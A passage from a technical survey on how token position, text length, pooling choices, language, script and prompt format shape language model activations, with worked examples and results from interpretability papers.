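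PC1's score is about what we would expect if it only marked the first token. In a text of 77 tokens, the logarithm of the first position is 0, while the average over all positions is 3.4. A variable equal to 1 for the first token and 0 for the rest would therefore explain about 18% of the variance in log position. PC1 explains 17% in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, where the first token is the only extreme one. Removing PC1 from GPT-2's activations causes a similar loss, lowering the R² from 0.99 to 0.83.

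Delisle and Tan also tried random directions, and the better ones scored about 0.2, as well as PC1 did. A random direction nearly always overlaps slightly with PC1, and PC1 is so large that a small fraction of it is enough to mark the first token. For random directions at right angles to PC1, the corresponding scores were between 0.02 and 0.08. Most of the information about position therefore lies outside PC1 and is spread over several directions, as a curve in about ten dimensions would be.

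In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find that activations also vary with kinds of position other than a token's index in the input. SAEs are networks that learn, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few directions called features. Most features are active on few tokens, but the researchers studied those in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. They projected activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto each of these features' directions, and correlated the results with the token's distance from the start of the input, from the last line break and from the last full stop.

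For each distance, a group of features stood out with a rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value. Features that track position in the input occur throughout the model, while those that track position in a paragraph or sentence are mostly found before layer 10. The paragraph features did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted purely as formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs. The distinction between sentence and paragraph features is less certain, because full stops and line breaks tend to occur together.

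Song and Zhong's position means capture almost none of the variation from a token's position within its sentence. Sentences begin at different places in different texts, so averaging the activations at position 40 mixes tokens from the beginning, middle and end of sentences. The variation stays in the remainder, where it is easy to mistake for an effect of the token's meaning.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of such a local position. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. To do this, the model needs the number of characters since the last line break, but its input is tokens, not characters. On ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, a linear probe after layer 1 predicted this count with an R² of 0.985.

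They then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 means lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of the variance among them. This percentage does not measure how much of the total variance the count accounts for. Together, ten features of a sparse dictionary cover the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows.

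The curve resembles the one that Song and Zhong found for position in the input. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it bends through a few dimensions as a compromise. A separate direction for each of 150 counts would use up too much of the residual stream, and with a single direction the model could not distinguish neighbouring counts reliably enough. The model also uses the curve to predict line breaks, since the predictions changed accordingly when the researchers swapped in the mean for a different count.

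### How position enters without a position vector

GPT-2 learns one vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding. These vectors form a helix, which was still clearly visible in the middle layers when Ning and colleagues plotted the model's activations averaged over texts.

Llama and many later models use rotary encoding instead, which adds nothing to the residual stream. Within each attention head, the model rotates the query at position $t$ by angles proportional to $t$, and the key at position $j$ by angles proportional to $j$, with the same constants. Rotating two vectors by the same angle does not change their inner product, so the match between query and key depends on position only through the distance $t-j$. The model does not rotate the value vectors. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance from the query and also adds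 no vector to the residual stream.

Even so, position appears in these models' activations within one layer. Song and Zhong's relative norm is 0.01 at BLOOM's embedding, between 0.12 and 0.15 one layer later, and about 0.35 by the fifth layer.

The likely source is the first token, which stands out because it can attend only to itself. In the simplest case, the token at position $t$ attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, so it receives $1/t$ of the first token's value vector, a fraction that depends only on its position. Later layers can transform this into other functions of position.

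In this simple case, early positions should differ a lot and late ones hardly at all. The trace falls from 1 to 1/2 between the first two tokens, but only from 1/500 to 1/501 between the 500th and 501st. Ning and colleagues saw this pattern in a Llama model. When they averaged activations over texts, the early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud of later ones. They note that their plots cannot separate the effects of rotary encoding from those of averaging over a growing number of earlier tokens.

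Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, tested the idea more directly by averaging the activations at each position over 32,000 texts. They used several versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, that they had trained further, including one with rotary encoding and one with no position encoding. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinct averages, and the rest were nearly alike. By layer 7, the averages were distinct at every position, even in the model without position encoding.

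The researchers tested where later tokens get their position information by changing what attention received from earlier tokens and comparing the average activations beyond token 256 before and after the change. In the model with rotary encoding, removing the position-specific part of tokens 1 to 4 reduced the cosine similarity between the old and new averages to 0.17, while removing it from tokens 4 to 256 left the similarity at 0.99. Removing the text-specific part of tokens 1 to 4 also had almost no effect.

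Dong and colleagues conclude that the first few tokens act as anchors for all later positions. Their experiment is not clean evidence for this, because the decisive change, removing only the position-specific part of the average vector of tokens 1 to 4, also raised the model's perplexity from 6 to over 1,000. Removing the whole average vector, including the part shared with other positions, did much less damage, with a similarity of 0.85 and a perplexity of 12. Attention sinks probably explain the difference. A sink's value vector is close to zero because its position-specific part cancels the shared part. Removing only one of these parts would leave a large vector, which every head that relies on the sink would then add to every token.

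A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers restricted each token's attention to the 512 tokens before it. If information about position spreads from the start of the text, it can advance by only 512 tokens per layer under this restriction. The number of positions with distinct averages did grow by 512 with each layer.

### How length enters a pooled vector

Song and Zhong gave every context the same number of tokens. Texts in a collection of tasks rarely have equal lengths, since an arithmetic question may have 10 tokens and a text to summarise may have several hundred. Averaging each text's activations into one vector therefore turns the effect of token position into an effect of text length.

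The average of the activations in a text of $n$ tokens contains the term

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{pos}_t$$

which depends on $n$ but not on what the text says. It is the average of the first $n$ points of the position curve, so texts of different lengths get different vectors even if everything else about them is equal.

The extreme first token described earlier gives the simplest case. Suppose it has size $S$ along one direction, and that the other tokens have almost nothing there. The average is then $S/n$. With $S = 1{,}000$:

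| Tokens in the text | First token's contribution to the average | Change if the text gets one more token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | −9.1 |
| 20 | 50 | −2.4 |
| 50 | 20 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 10 | −0.1 |
| 500 | 2 | −0.004 |

If half the texts in a dataset have 10 tokens and half have 100, this direction has a variance of 2,025, about twenty times that of the language coordinate in the worked example. PC1 of the pooled vectors would therefore measure length, and 2-means would separate short texts from long ones. If length correlated with task, the clusters would look like task clusters. Trained probes can also pick up length instead of task, so careful studies match their classes for length.

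The effect is strongest among short texts, where one extra token can noticeably move the pooled vector, and it fades slowly as texts get longer. If the first token's activation vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, it contributes more to the average than the rest combined until the text has about 100 tokens.

Leaving the first token out of the average removes the $S/n$ term, provided no other token is extreme. The rest of the position curve remains, and because early positions differ most from the others, the average over a short text still differs from the average over a long one, though by much less.

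Length also changes how widely the pooled vectors scatter. Let $s^2$ now stand for the variance of single tokens around their position means, summed over all coordinates, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two tokens of the same text, taken to be the same for every pair. The variance of the pooled vectors is then

$$v(n)=s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Tokens of one text share a topic and a language, so the variance falls more slowly with length than it would for independent tokens, and it levels off at $\rho s^2$. With $\rho=0.1$, it falls from $0.19s^2$ at 10 tokens to $0.109s^2$ at 100. With independent tokens ($\rho=0$), it would fall to a tenth over the same range. Short texts therefore lie further from the centre in all directions, and a clustering method may treat them as outliers even if their content is ordinary.

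For the same reason, long texts look more alike. If all pooled vectors share a mean $m$, the cosine similarity of two unrelated texts of length $n$ is roughly

$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+v(n)}$$

and this rises as $v(n)$ falls.

Keeping only the last token avoids both the averaging of an extreme first token and the change in scatter. However, the last token of a text with $n$ tokens sits at position $n$, so its activation includes $\mathrm{pos}_n$ in full. Delisle and Tan's regressions recovered position from single activations with an R² above 0.9, so a probe on last tokens should recover the text's length about as well. The effect may be small for long texts, since late positions differ little from one another in models with rotary encoding.

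### Measured length effects

The cleanest way to test the effect of length is to cut the same texts to different lengths. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. At each length, it measured the comments' similarity as the squared norm of their mean embedding, which equals the average cosine similarity over all pairs when each embedding has norm 1. With BGE, a sentence-embedding model, similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the comments got longer. Length alone caused the rise, because the authors and topics stayed the same.

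Comments that were naturally short or long showed the same tendency. With DeBERTa, a general language model, the average similarity was 0.879 for random pairs of comments under 15 words and 0.970 for random pairs over 120 words. By the formula above, the scatter relative to the shared mean fell by a factor of about 4.5 while length increased at least eightfold. This decline is slower than $1/n$, as expected if tokens of the same text are correlated. This comparison is weaker evidence than the results from cut comments, because people write short and long comments about different things.

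Longer comments also tend to have a higher cosine similarity to the mean direction of the whole collection. The correlation between this similarity and log length was 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE. Anyone who used these similarities to test whether online writing is becoming more uniform would mistake an increase in comment length for an increase in uniformity.

In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, subtracting the mean embedding before comparing texts changed the effect of length but did not remove it. DeBERTa's similarities became U-shaped, higher for the shortest and longest cuts than for those in between. This is roughly to be expected if each length has its own mean, because subtracting one overall mean would leave very short texts displaced together in one direction and very long texts in another.

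Length itself may not be the right variable. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) agrees that embeddings of long texts crowd together, an effect known as length-induced embedding collapse, and proves that pooling produces this crowding. But it argues that the main predictor of severe crowding is semantic shift, meaning how much the content changes within a text. Length could not explain all of its results, because crowding differed even when all the texts were the same length.

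The two findings are compatible if a pooled vector's position depends on how many different things are averaged. A text that repeats one sentence fifty times has a high $\rho$ and nearly the same pooled vector as the single sentence, while a text of the same length that covers fifty subjects has a low $\rho$ and a pooled vector close to the mean of the whole collection. Longer texts usually have more varied content, so cutting comments from 150 words to 10 reduces both length and shift. The experiment therefore shows that length has an effect, but not how much of that effect would remain if the content stayed uniform. Matching texts for length may not be enough in a study of tasks, because a 300-token story and a 300-token list of unrelated questions can differ in how close their pooled vectors are to the mean for reasons unrelated to the task.

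### Choosing how to pool

The last token's activation often carries less information about a text's category than an average over many tokens. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for the sentiment, news topic or emotion of a text, using 20 SAE features at a time. Across eight models, accuracy was 74% to 81% with features averaged over up to 64 tokens and 56% to 72% with features of the last token alone. The last token was worse in every model, by 8 to 18 percentage points. This is likely because these texts end in ordinary words or full stops, where the activation mainly serves to predict what comes next. The gap may well be smaller for prompts that end in a question, because the model has to begin its answer from the last token.

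The 64-token limit in that experiment also restricts the effect of length, since all texts beyond the limit contribute the same number of tokens. Averaging over a fixed range of positions, such as tokens 2 to 33, makes the number of tokens the same for every text. It also excludes the first token and gives every pooled vector the same average of position means. However, texts too short to fill the range have to be dropped, and the end of a long text, where a prompt often states the task, has no direct influence on the result.

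## The language a text is written in

Texts in the same language have activations shifted by roughly the same vector, so each language has its own mean. Activations vary around these means in much the same directions in all languages.

### A mean and a subspace for each language

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, studied XLM-R, a model trained to fill in missing tokens in 100 languages. They used about 262,000 tokens of web text in each of 88 languages. At each layer, they described a language $A$ by its mean activation $\mu_A$ and a matrix $V_A$ whose columns are the directions in which its activations vary most. They kept enough directions to cover a fixed share of the language's variance, which took 335 of the model's 768 dimensions for the median language.

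To test whether this description captures what the model uses, they replaced each activation $x$ in the running model with its projection:

$$\mathrm{Proj}_A(x)=V_AV_A^{T}(x-\mu_A)+\mu_A$$

The projection keeps only the part of $x$'s deviation from a language's mean that lies along that language's directions. Perplexity in language $A$ rose only slightly when the projection used $A$'s own mean and directions. It rose a great deal with the mean and directions of another language $B$, but either could have caused the increase, so the researchers combined $B$'s directions with $A$'s mean. In the middle layers, perplexity was then only moderately higher than with $A$'s own directions, so most of the increase had come from using $B$'s mean.

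Comparing the languages' spread directly, ignoring their means, gave a similar result. In layers 6 to 11, the spread of two languages differed on average by about as much as one language's spread differs from a copy of itself rotated by less than five degrees.

The researchers then moved activations from language $A$ to language $B$ by adding $\mu_B-\mu_A$. If the means encode the language, the model should start to predict words of language $B$. It did, and more so when the researchers also projected the activations onto $B$'s subspace. With both changes, the proportion of predicted tokens in $B$'s vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, while the proportion in $A$'s vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. (The initial 10% comes from words that the two languages share.) These percentages don't measure whether the predictions made sense.

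Experiments on newer models, which predict the next token, give mixed results on how far such changes control the output. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) found that a small set of coordinates, the same across layers, governs the output language. As few as 50 sentences were enough to identify these coordinates, and changing them switched the language while preserving the content. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) added language directions to the activations, which systematically shifted the scores of possible next tokens but gave only limited control over the generated text.

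Chang and colleagues also looked for the axes that best separate languages, using linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds directions along which the group means are far apart relative to the spread within each group. On the first few axes, languages clustered loosely by family in the middle layers, and more by script in the early layers and the last layer. The axes hardly changed from layer to layer. Those computed at layer 8 gave nearly identical plots for layers 5 to 9, as expected if later layers don't change most of this information in the residual stream.

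The same method found axes for token position and part of speech that work across languages, so nouns in different languages lie close together on the part-of-speech axes. These axes were often orthogonal to the language axes. Chang and colleagues note that this may mean little, because small subspaces of a high-dimensional space are likely to be nearly orthogonal. LDA also chooses axes without regard to how much of the total variance they account for, so a clean separation on an LDA plot is not evidence that language dominates the activations.

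### Parallel sentences in two languages

A parallel corpus, which contains the same sentences in several languages, can be used to test whether activations are organised mainly by language or by meaning. The test checks whether the activation nearest to a sentence's own comes from its translation or from another sentence in the same language.

Suppose each activation has one coordinate for language and one for meaning. On the meaning coordinate, "The cat is asleep" has the value 2, "The dog is asleep" has 1, and "The bank raised its rates" has −2. Each French translation has the same value as its original. The distances from "The cat is asleep" are then:

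| Distance to | Language means 6 apart | Language means 2 apart | Each language's mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its French translation | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| "The dog is asleep" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The bank raised its rates" | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the means are 6 apart, all three English sentences have English nearest neighbours. When they are 2 apart, the bank sentence is closest to its translation, but the cat and dog sentences are still closest to each other. A sentence is closest to its translation only if the gap between the languages is smaller than the distance to the most similar sentence in the same language. The result therefore depends on the corpus as well as the model. A large collection of parliamentary speeches contains many near-duplicates in each language, while a list of eight sentences on unrelated subjects contains none.

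*LAReQA* (Roy, Constant and colleagues, 2020) calls alignment weak if a sentence's nearest neighbour among the French sentences is its translation, and strong if relevant sentences in any language are closer to it than irrelevant ones in the same language. All three columns of the table show weak alignment, but only the last also shows strong alignment.

Subtracting each language's mean makes weak alignment strong here because the languages differ only by a shift. In real models, the differences are less simple. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) tried an early version of mean subtraction on mBERT, an older model of the same kind as XLM-R. It averaged the difference between English and German vectors over 5,000 sentence pairs, added the average to each English vector, and searched for the closest German sentence.

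*On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2020) reports a larger test with 3,000 sentences in six languages. Subtracting the language means raised the rate at which the nearest candidate was the right translation from 77.6% to 83.8% in mBERT, and from 88.3% to 92.3% in XLM-R. All the candidates were in the target language, so a sentence in the query's own language could not be retrieved by mistake. In the worked example, centering would not change the result of such a test, since it moves all the French sentences by the same amount along a coordinate unrelated to meaning. The improvement suggests that in real models the language means overlap somewhat with directions that carry meaning, or that they distort the cosine similarities used for the search. A linear map fitted to at most a few thousand translated sentences reached 98.3%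 in mBERT and 99.6% in XLM-R, so languages probably differ by more than a constant shift.

Centering also left much of the language information in place. A linear classifier could still tell which of 73 languages a text was in 85% of the time from mBERT's averaged vectors, down from 96%. This is odd, because if all languages had exactly the same mean, a linear classifier trained in the standard way should do no better than chance. Accuracy did fall to chance with older, fixed word vectors, from 99.5% to 2.3% for 44 languages. Perhaps the means that Libovický and colleagues subtracted from mBERT's vectors didn't quite match those of the texts they classified.

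Training can widen or narrow the gap between languages. Roy and colleagues trained mBERT to match questions with answers, then tested it on a pool of answers in 11 languages, scoring it from 0 to 1 on how highly it ranked the right ones. In one version, each training question came with an answer in its own language, while many of the wrong answers were in other languages. The model could rule out those wrong answers by language alone, and it scored 0.23. When all the wrong answers were in the question's language too, this was no longer possible, and the score rose to 0.52. Training on questions and answers in different languages raised it to 0.66.

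This fits the hypothesis in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) that a text's language takes up more of a model's representations when it is informative for the task and easy to recognise. Both conditions hold for next-token prediction, since a French sentence nearly always continues in French.

### Language across the layers

The usual account of current models is that the first and last layers are specific to each language, while the middle layers share one representation. Its accuracy depends on whether we measure how easily a text's language can be identified from the activations or how much of their variation the language causes.

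Classifiers can identify a text's language from a model's activations at almost every layer. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* trained a linear classifier to recognise about 200 languages from averaged activations in Llama 3.2 1B. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at layer 1 and never fell below 0.88. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes for five languages on six larger models. Average accuracy after the first layer already ranged from 93% to 99.8% across the models.

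Kim and Lee emphasise how suddenly this happens. Before the first layer, their probes were about 20% accurate, which is chance for five languages. But they used only the final token, whose vector at that point contains nothing about the earlier tokens, so no probe could tell apart texts in different languages that end with the same token. The jump in accuracy probably shows attention bringing in the rest of the sentence, and would be much smaller with vectors averaged across tokens.

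*CLaS-Bench* (2026) concludes that early layers are language-agnostic, which seems to contradict these results. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its language vectors were most distinct in layers 22 to 32, and its probes passed 99% accuracy only from layer 14. It measured distinctness by cosine similarity, which is high whenever vectors share a large common part. Two language vectors can be very similar by this measure and still differ enough for a probe to separate them. Kim and Lee could separate languages after one layer of the base version of the same model.

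The parallel sentences in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* gave a similarly flat profile across layers. At layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98% and 99% of the Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences were closest to their own language's mean. The paper takes this as evidence that language remains the main organising factor throughout. In the worked example, however, every sentence is closest to its own language's mean no matter how small the gap between the means is, because the meaning coordinate adds equally to the distance from both. The test is a simple probe, and gives little evidence of whether language or meaning causes more of the variation.

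That requires comparing pairs of sentences. *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, a blog post by dnhkng, does this with one sentence on each of eight topics, translated into eight languages. The test is small, but it crosses every topic with every language and covers four recent large models. In the first two principal components, sentences clustered by language in the early layers, by topic in the middle layers and by language again near the end. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, translations of the same sentence were more similar to each other than different sentences in the same language were, from about layer 10 to layer 45.

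The average cosine similarities for that model allow a rough estimate of variance shares:

| Pair of sentences | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same content, different languages | 0.902 |
| Same language, different content | 0.891 |
| Different language and content | 0.829 |

If each vector has length 1 and is the sum of a common part, a language part, a content part and a remainder, then sharing a language raises the similarity by the variance of the language part. That variance is 0.891 − 0.829 = 0.062. By the same reasoning, the variance of the content part is 0.073. The total variance is 1 − 0.829 = 0.171, so language accounts for about 36%, content for 43%, and the remainder for 21%.

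These shares combine all layers, so they hide changes with depth. They also depend on the chosen topics, which are very different, and the chosen languages, which use seven scripts. dnhkng describes the raw figures as centered, which is odd because subtracting the mean of all 64 vectors would normally bring the average similarity close to zero. However, the estimate uses only differences between the three figures, so a common component left in the vectors would not affect it.

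In other measurements, extreme tokens almost completely hide the effect of language. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared methods for measuring how much 21 models share representations between languages, using 1,012 parallel sentences in ten languages. One method keeps the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, fits a normal distribution to each language's tokens, and calculates the percentage of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own language's. For Qwen3-8B, this percentage peaked at 90%, which looks like very strong sharing.

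But at that layer, two components held 98% of the variance, and language probes showed that most of the information about language lay in the components the method had discarded. If the two remaining components held no information about language, a token would fit its own language best one time in ten, and the count would be 90%. The two components may well reflect the few extreme tokens that Delisle and Tan found to be responsible for PC1 in the base version of this model.

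The method makes the opposite error on XGLM-4.5B, an older multilingual model. This model's variance was spread over 1,702 components, and the method measured almost no sharing (3%). An alternative sharing score, based on each token's five nearest neighbours in the full space, was 0.44 for XGLM and 0.63 for Qwen3-8B on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the 21 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well skills learned in English transferred to other languages. Holmström and colleagues therefore recommend it over the first method.

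### English as a pivot, or a shared space

If the middle layers use a representation shared across languages, it might be English, with the model in effect translating its input, or it might not be specific to any language.

Much of the evidence that models use English as an internal pivot comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer and shows which tokens the model would predict from there. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied it to Llama-2 with prompts in other languages and found signs of such a pivot. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) checked whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared at intermediate layers, such as "vegetables" when Llama-3.1-70B, given a Dutch prompt, was about to produce "groenten". English equivalents appeared most often in Gemma-2-27b and less often in Aya-23-35B,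 a more multilingual model.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* gives another explanation. The middle layers might represent concepts in a space that is merely biased towards English. Activations would then lie closer to English output tokens without any translation taking place. The logit lens cannot easily rule this out because it can only map activations to tokens. Even a concept that belonged to no language would be mapped to some word, and in a model trained mostly on English, that word would often be English.

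*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) offers evidence that languages share a representation space in the model. It used activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another. With translation prompts, patching could separate the concept from the output language, which would be hard if the concept existed only as an English word.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages other than English, then removed the direction of this average from the vectors of the English original and an English paraphrase. This made the two much less similar, so the average must have captured part of the English sentence's meaning. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high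 in the central ones.

Their similarity measure helps explain how languages can share a space while a text's language can still be read from its activations. It is based on whether sentences that are neighbours in one set have counterparts that are neighbours in the other. Moving a whole set by a constant vector changes no distances within it, so two languages can get a perfect score even if their means are far apart.

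In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same activations in up to 12 models and got different results for the language of those activations. The logit lens gave the most weight to English. A second method, which compared each activation with the distribution of activations for each language, more often favoured the language of the prompt. The tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, also more often favoured the prompt's language, but this may be because the correction pulls intermediate activations towards the language of the final output.

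The strength of English words as competitors in translation between non-English languages also varied by model. It was highest in Llama-2, lower in Aya-23, and lowest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Languages stayed separate through nearly all of OLMo-2's layers but mixed early in the other models. It may matter that OLMo-2-7B is also the model in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations.

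Bayazit and colleagues decline to say which method is right. The patching and translation experiments seem to make a shared space with an English bias more likely, at least for models trained mostly on English. Calling that space "language-neutral" is too strong, though, because a probe can still identify the text's language from the middle layers.

### Script, tokens and topic

A language usually comes with its own script, tokens and typical subjects, and a difference between two languages' mean activations can come from any of these. The 200-language classifier, for example, recognised Thai almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.99 to 1.00, but scored only 0.74 to 0.77 on Hindi. Thai was the only language in the data written in Thai script, while Hindi shares the Devanagari script with several others, and the classifier confused these languages with one another.

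Tokenization can also make the same text differ in length between languages. A tokenizer with few tokens for a script splits words in that script into many pieces, so a translation may have far more tokens than the original, and its pooled vector will differ for the reasons given in the previous section. To avoid a related problem, Holmström and colleagues sampled 10,000 tokens from each language so that languages with more tokens per sentence did not get more weight.

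Unless the texts are translations of one another, differences in topic get mixed up with differences in language. Chang and colleagues used ordinary web text, so they warn that their language axes probably reflect differences in what people write about in each language. Such differences can also distort the results of subtracting each language's mean. Suppose that four in five English texts are about banks (−2 on the meaning coordinate) and the rest are about cats (2), while in French the proportions are reversed. The English mean is then −1.2 on that coordinate and the French mean is 1.2. After subtraction, the English bank text is at −0.8, its French translation is at −3.2 and the French cat text is at 0.8. The English bank text is then closer to the French text about cats than to its own translation.

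A parallel corpus prevents this by giving every language the same content, but script and tokens still differ. Comparing languages with the same script, such as Spanish and Portuguese, removes most of the effect of script. Removing the effect of tokens as well requires sentences spelled identically in both languages. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* collected 70, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). It put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each one, then averaged the activations over the ambiguous sentence's tokens only. The average moved towards the mean of the preceding language. Since the tokens were the same, this shift must come from the context. The effect was smaller in the first and last layers, so script and vocabulary may account for more of the difference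 between languages there.

The effect of language can be mistaken for another effect even in a parallel corpus, where the content is the same in every language. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, used 9,000 test examples in 15 African languages, all from one translated benchmark, to test whether activations can predict when a larger model will improve on a smaller one's answer. One statistic tested was how widely the directions of a text's token vectors spread. Most of its variation was between languages, and pooling the languages made its correlation with the improvement nearly five times as large as it was within them. The benefit of the larger model also varied by language. The largest model tested was 14.5 percentage points more accurate than the next largest on Amharic, but 22 points less accurate on Igbo.

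## Format, style and the clusters that tasks form

Even within one language, the same question can be written as a plain sentence, a multiple-choice item with lettered options, or a comment in a Python file. Layout, register (how formal or casual a text is) and sentence form (such as active or passive) all change activations. Tasks also tend to come in their own formats, so a cluster of prompts that seems to reflect a shared task may have formed because the prompts share a layout.

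### Why layout moves activations

The model receives layout as tokens, such as line breaks, option letters, brackets and words like "Answer:". These tokens have their own embeddings, and attention carries information about them to later tokens. Training also favours keeping track of layout, because it is a strong predictor of the next token. After four lettered options and "Answer:", the next token is nearly always a letter, while inside a Python function it is more likely to be an indent or a variable name.

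Pooling can enlarge the effect. If a prompt has 40 tokens of template (the fixed text around a question) and 20 tokens of question, its average activation is

$$\bar h=\tfrac{2}{3}T+\tfrac{1}{3}Q$$

where $T$ and $Q$ are the averages over the template and question tokens. If $T$ varies between templates as much as $Q$ varies between questions, and the two are independent, the template accounts for four times as much variance as the question. The real ratio is probably lower, because template tokens that follow the question also carry information about it. Keeping only the last token does not avoid the problem, since that token is often the template's closing colon.

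### Rewriting the surface and keeping the meaning

To measure the effect of wording, researchers rewrite a text without changing its meaning and subtract the original text's activation from the rewritten text's. The length of this difference, or displacement, is how far the rewrite moved the activation.

In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) did this for 1,400 sentences. Each sentence had about 24 rewrites in eight styles and about 21 edits that changed its meaning, for example by replacing "dolphins" with "whales". The researchers took the activations from the last token and rescaled every coordinate to a variance of 1.

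For Qwen2.5-7B, they compared how much the rewrites move activations along two sets of 256 directions. They measured this by the squared length of the part of the displacement that lies in the span of each set. One set is random. The other consists of the leading principal components of the displacements caused by changes of meaning, not of the activations themselves.

| Rewrite | Leading components | Random directions | Ratio |
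|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 2,257 | 208 | 10.9 |
| Casual | 3,168 | 340 | 9.3 |
| Question | 1,965 | 194 | 10.1 |
| Technical | 2,599 | 256 | 10.2 |
| Simplified | 2,889 | 292 | 9.9 |
| Verbose | 4,897 | 465 | 10.5 |
| Passive | 4,870 | 522 | 9.3 |
| Imperative | 3,196 | 325 | 9.8 |

The leading components respond about ten times as strongly as the random directions. Since 256 random directions out of the model's 3,584 capture about 7% of a displacement's squared length, the leading components must capture roughly 67% to 78%.

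Ahtesham and Zhong caution that the response depends on the length of the direction vectors. This matters mainly for a third set, which they trained to ignore rewrites. Its responses are only 7 to 14, but training could have lowered them partly by shortening the vectors. In each of the two sets in the table, the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the factor of ten is a fair comparison.

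The leading components also respond more strongly than the random directions to changes of meaning, so that factor doesn't mean they favour style over meaning. The response to a change of meaning is on average 0.76 times the response to a rewrite for the leading components, and 0.71 times for the random directions. Changes of wording and changes of meaning seem to share most of their large directions, so deleting a few top components to remove style may remove meaning too.

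The random directions are a better measure of how far activations moved, because they sample the whole displacement evenly. Their ratio is below 1 in all seven models (0.57 to 0.86), so the rewrites moved activations further than the changes of meaning did. We can also compare the rewrites with replacing a sentence by an unrelated one. With a variance of 1 per coordinate, two sentences picked at random from the collection differ by an average squared distance of 7,168, of which 256 random directions would pick up about 512. Putting a sentence in the passive gives 522, so by this estimate it moves the last token's activation about as far as swapping in a random sentence. Some of this movement may come only from a different final word or punctuation mark.

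However, the style rewrites changed most of a sentence, while many of the meaning edits replaced a single word. On 210 other pairs, where both kinds of edit kept most of the wording, the ratio for random directions was 1.32 in Qwen and 1.54 in Mistral, so changing the meaning moved the activations more than changing the style. Which of the two has the larger effect therefore depends heavily on how much text each edit changes.

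In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) crossed 500 questions from each of several datasets with 12 templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the activations for two templates grew from close to 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, unlike image classifiers, which pull members of a class together. The evidence for this is weak, since each layer adds to the residual stream and distances between different questions may grow just as much. More usefully for this section, they found that the template typically influenced the logits (the scores the model gives to possible next tokens) more than the question did. But logits are outputs, and a template could raise the scores of all the option letters without changing which one scores highest.

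Relative measures show a different pattern across layers. *TokDrift* (2025) used rules to rewrite code so that it split into different tokens, then compared activations before and after in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their cosine similarity was highest in the middle layers in most cases and dropped again at the output. Acevedo and colleagues found the same pattern for paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3.

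### Sentence form and style

Acevedo and colleagues also tested the reverse case, sentences that share only their form. They collected about 2,000 pairs with the same sequence of word classes, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". When they concatenated the activations of the last six tokens, their neighbour-based measure of similarity was above 0.7 at every layer, compared with 0 for random pairs. When they averaged the activations instead, which discards token order, the similarity fell but stayed above 0.4.

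To check that form was responsible, they averaged other sentences with the same word-class sequence and removed the direction of this average from each sentence. This reduced the similarity considerably, while removing the direction of a sentence's meaning, estimated from its translations, had no significant effect. However, sentences with the same word-class sequence also have the same number of words, so part of the similarity may come from length.

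Broader style is harder to isolate. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) tried to separate the content of 20,000 news headlines from their style, using pairs that a language model had written to share one but not the other. The learned "style" was mostly grammatical structure, because that was mainly what the same-style pairs shared.

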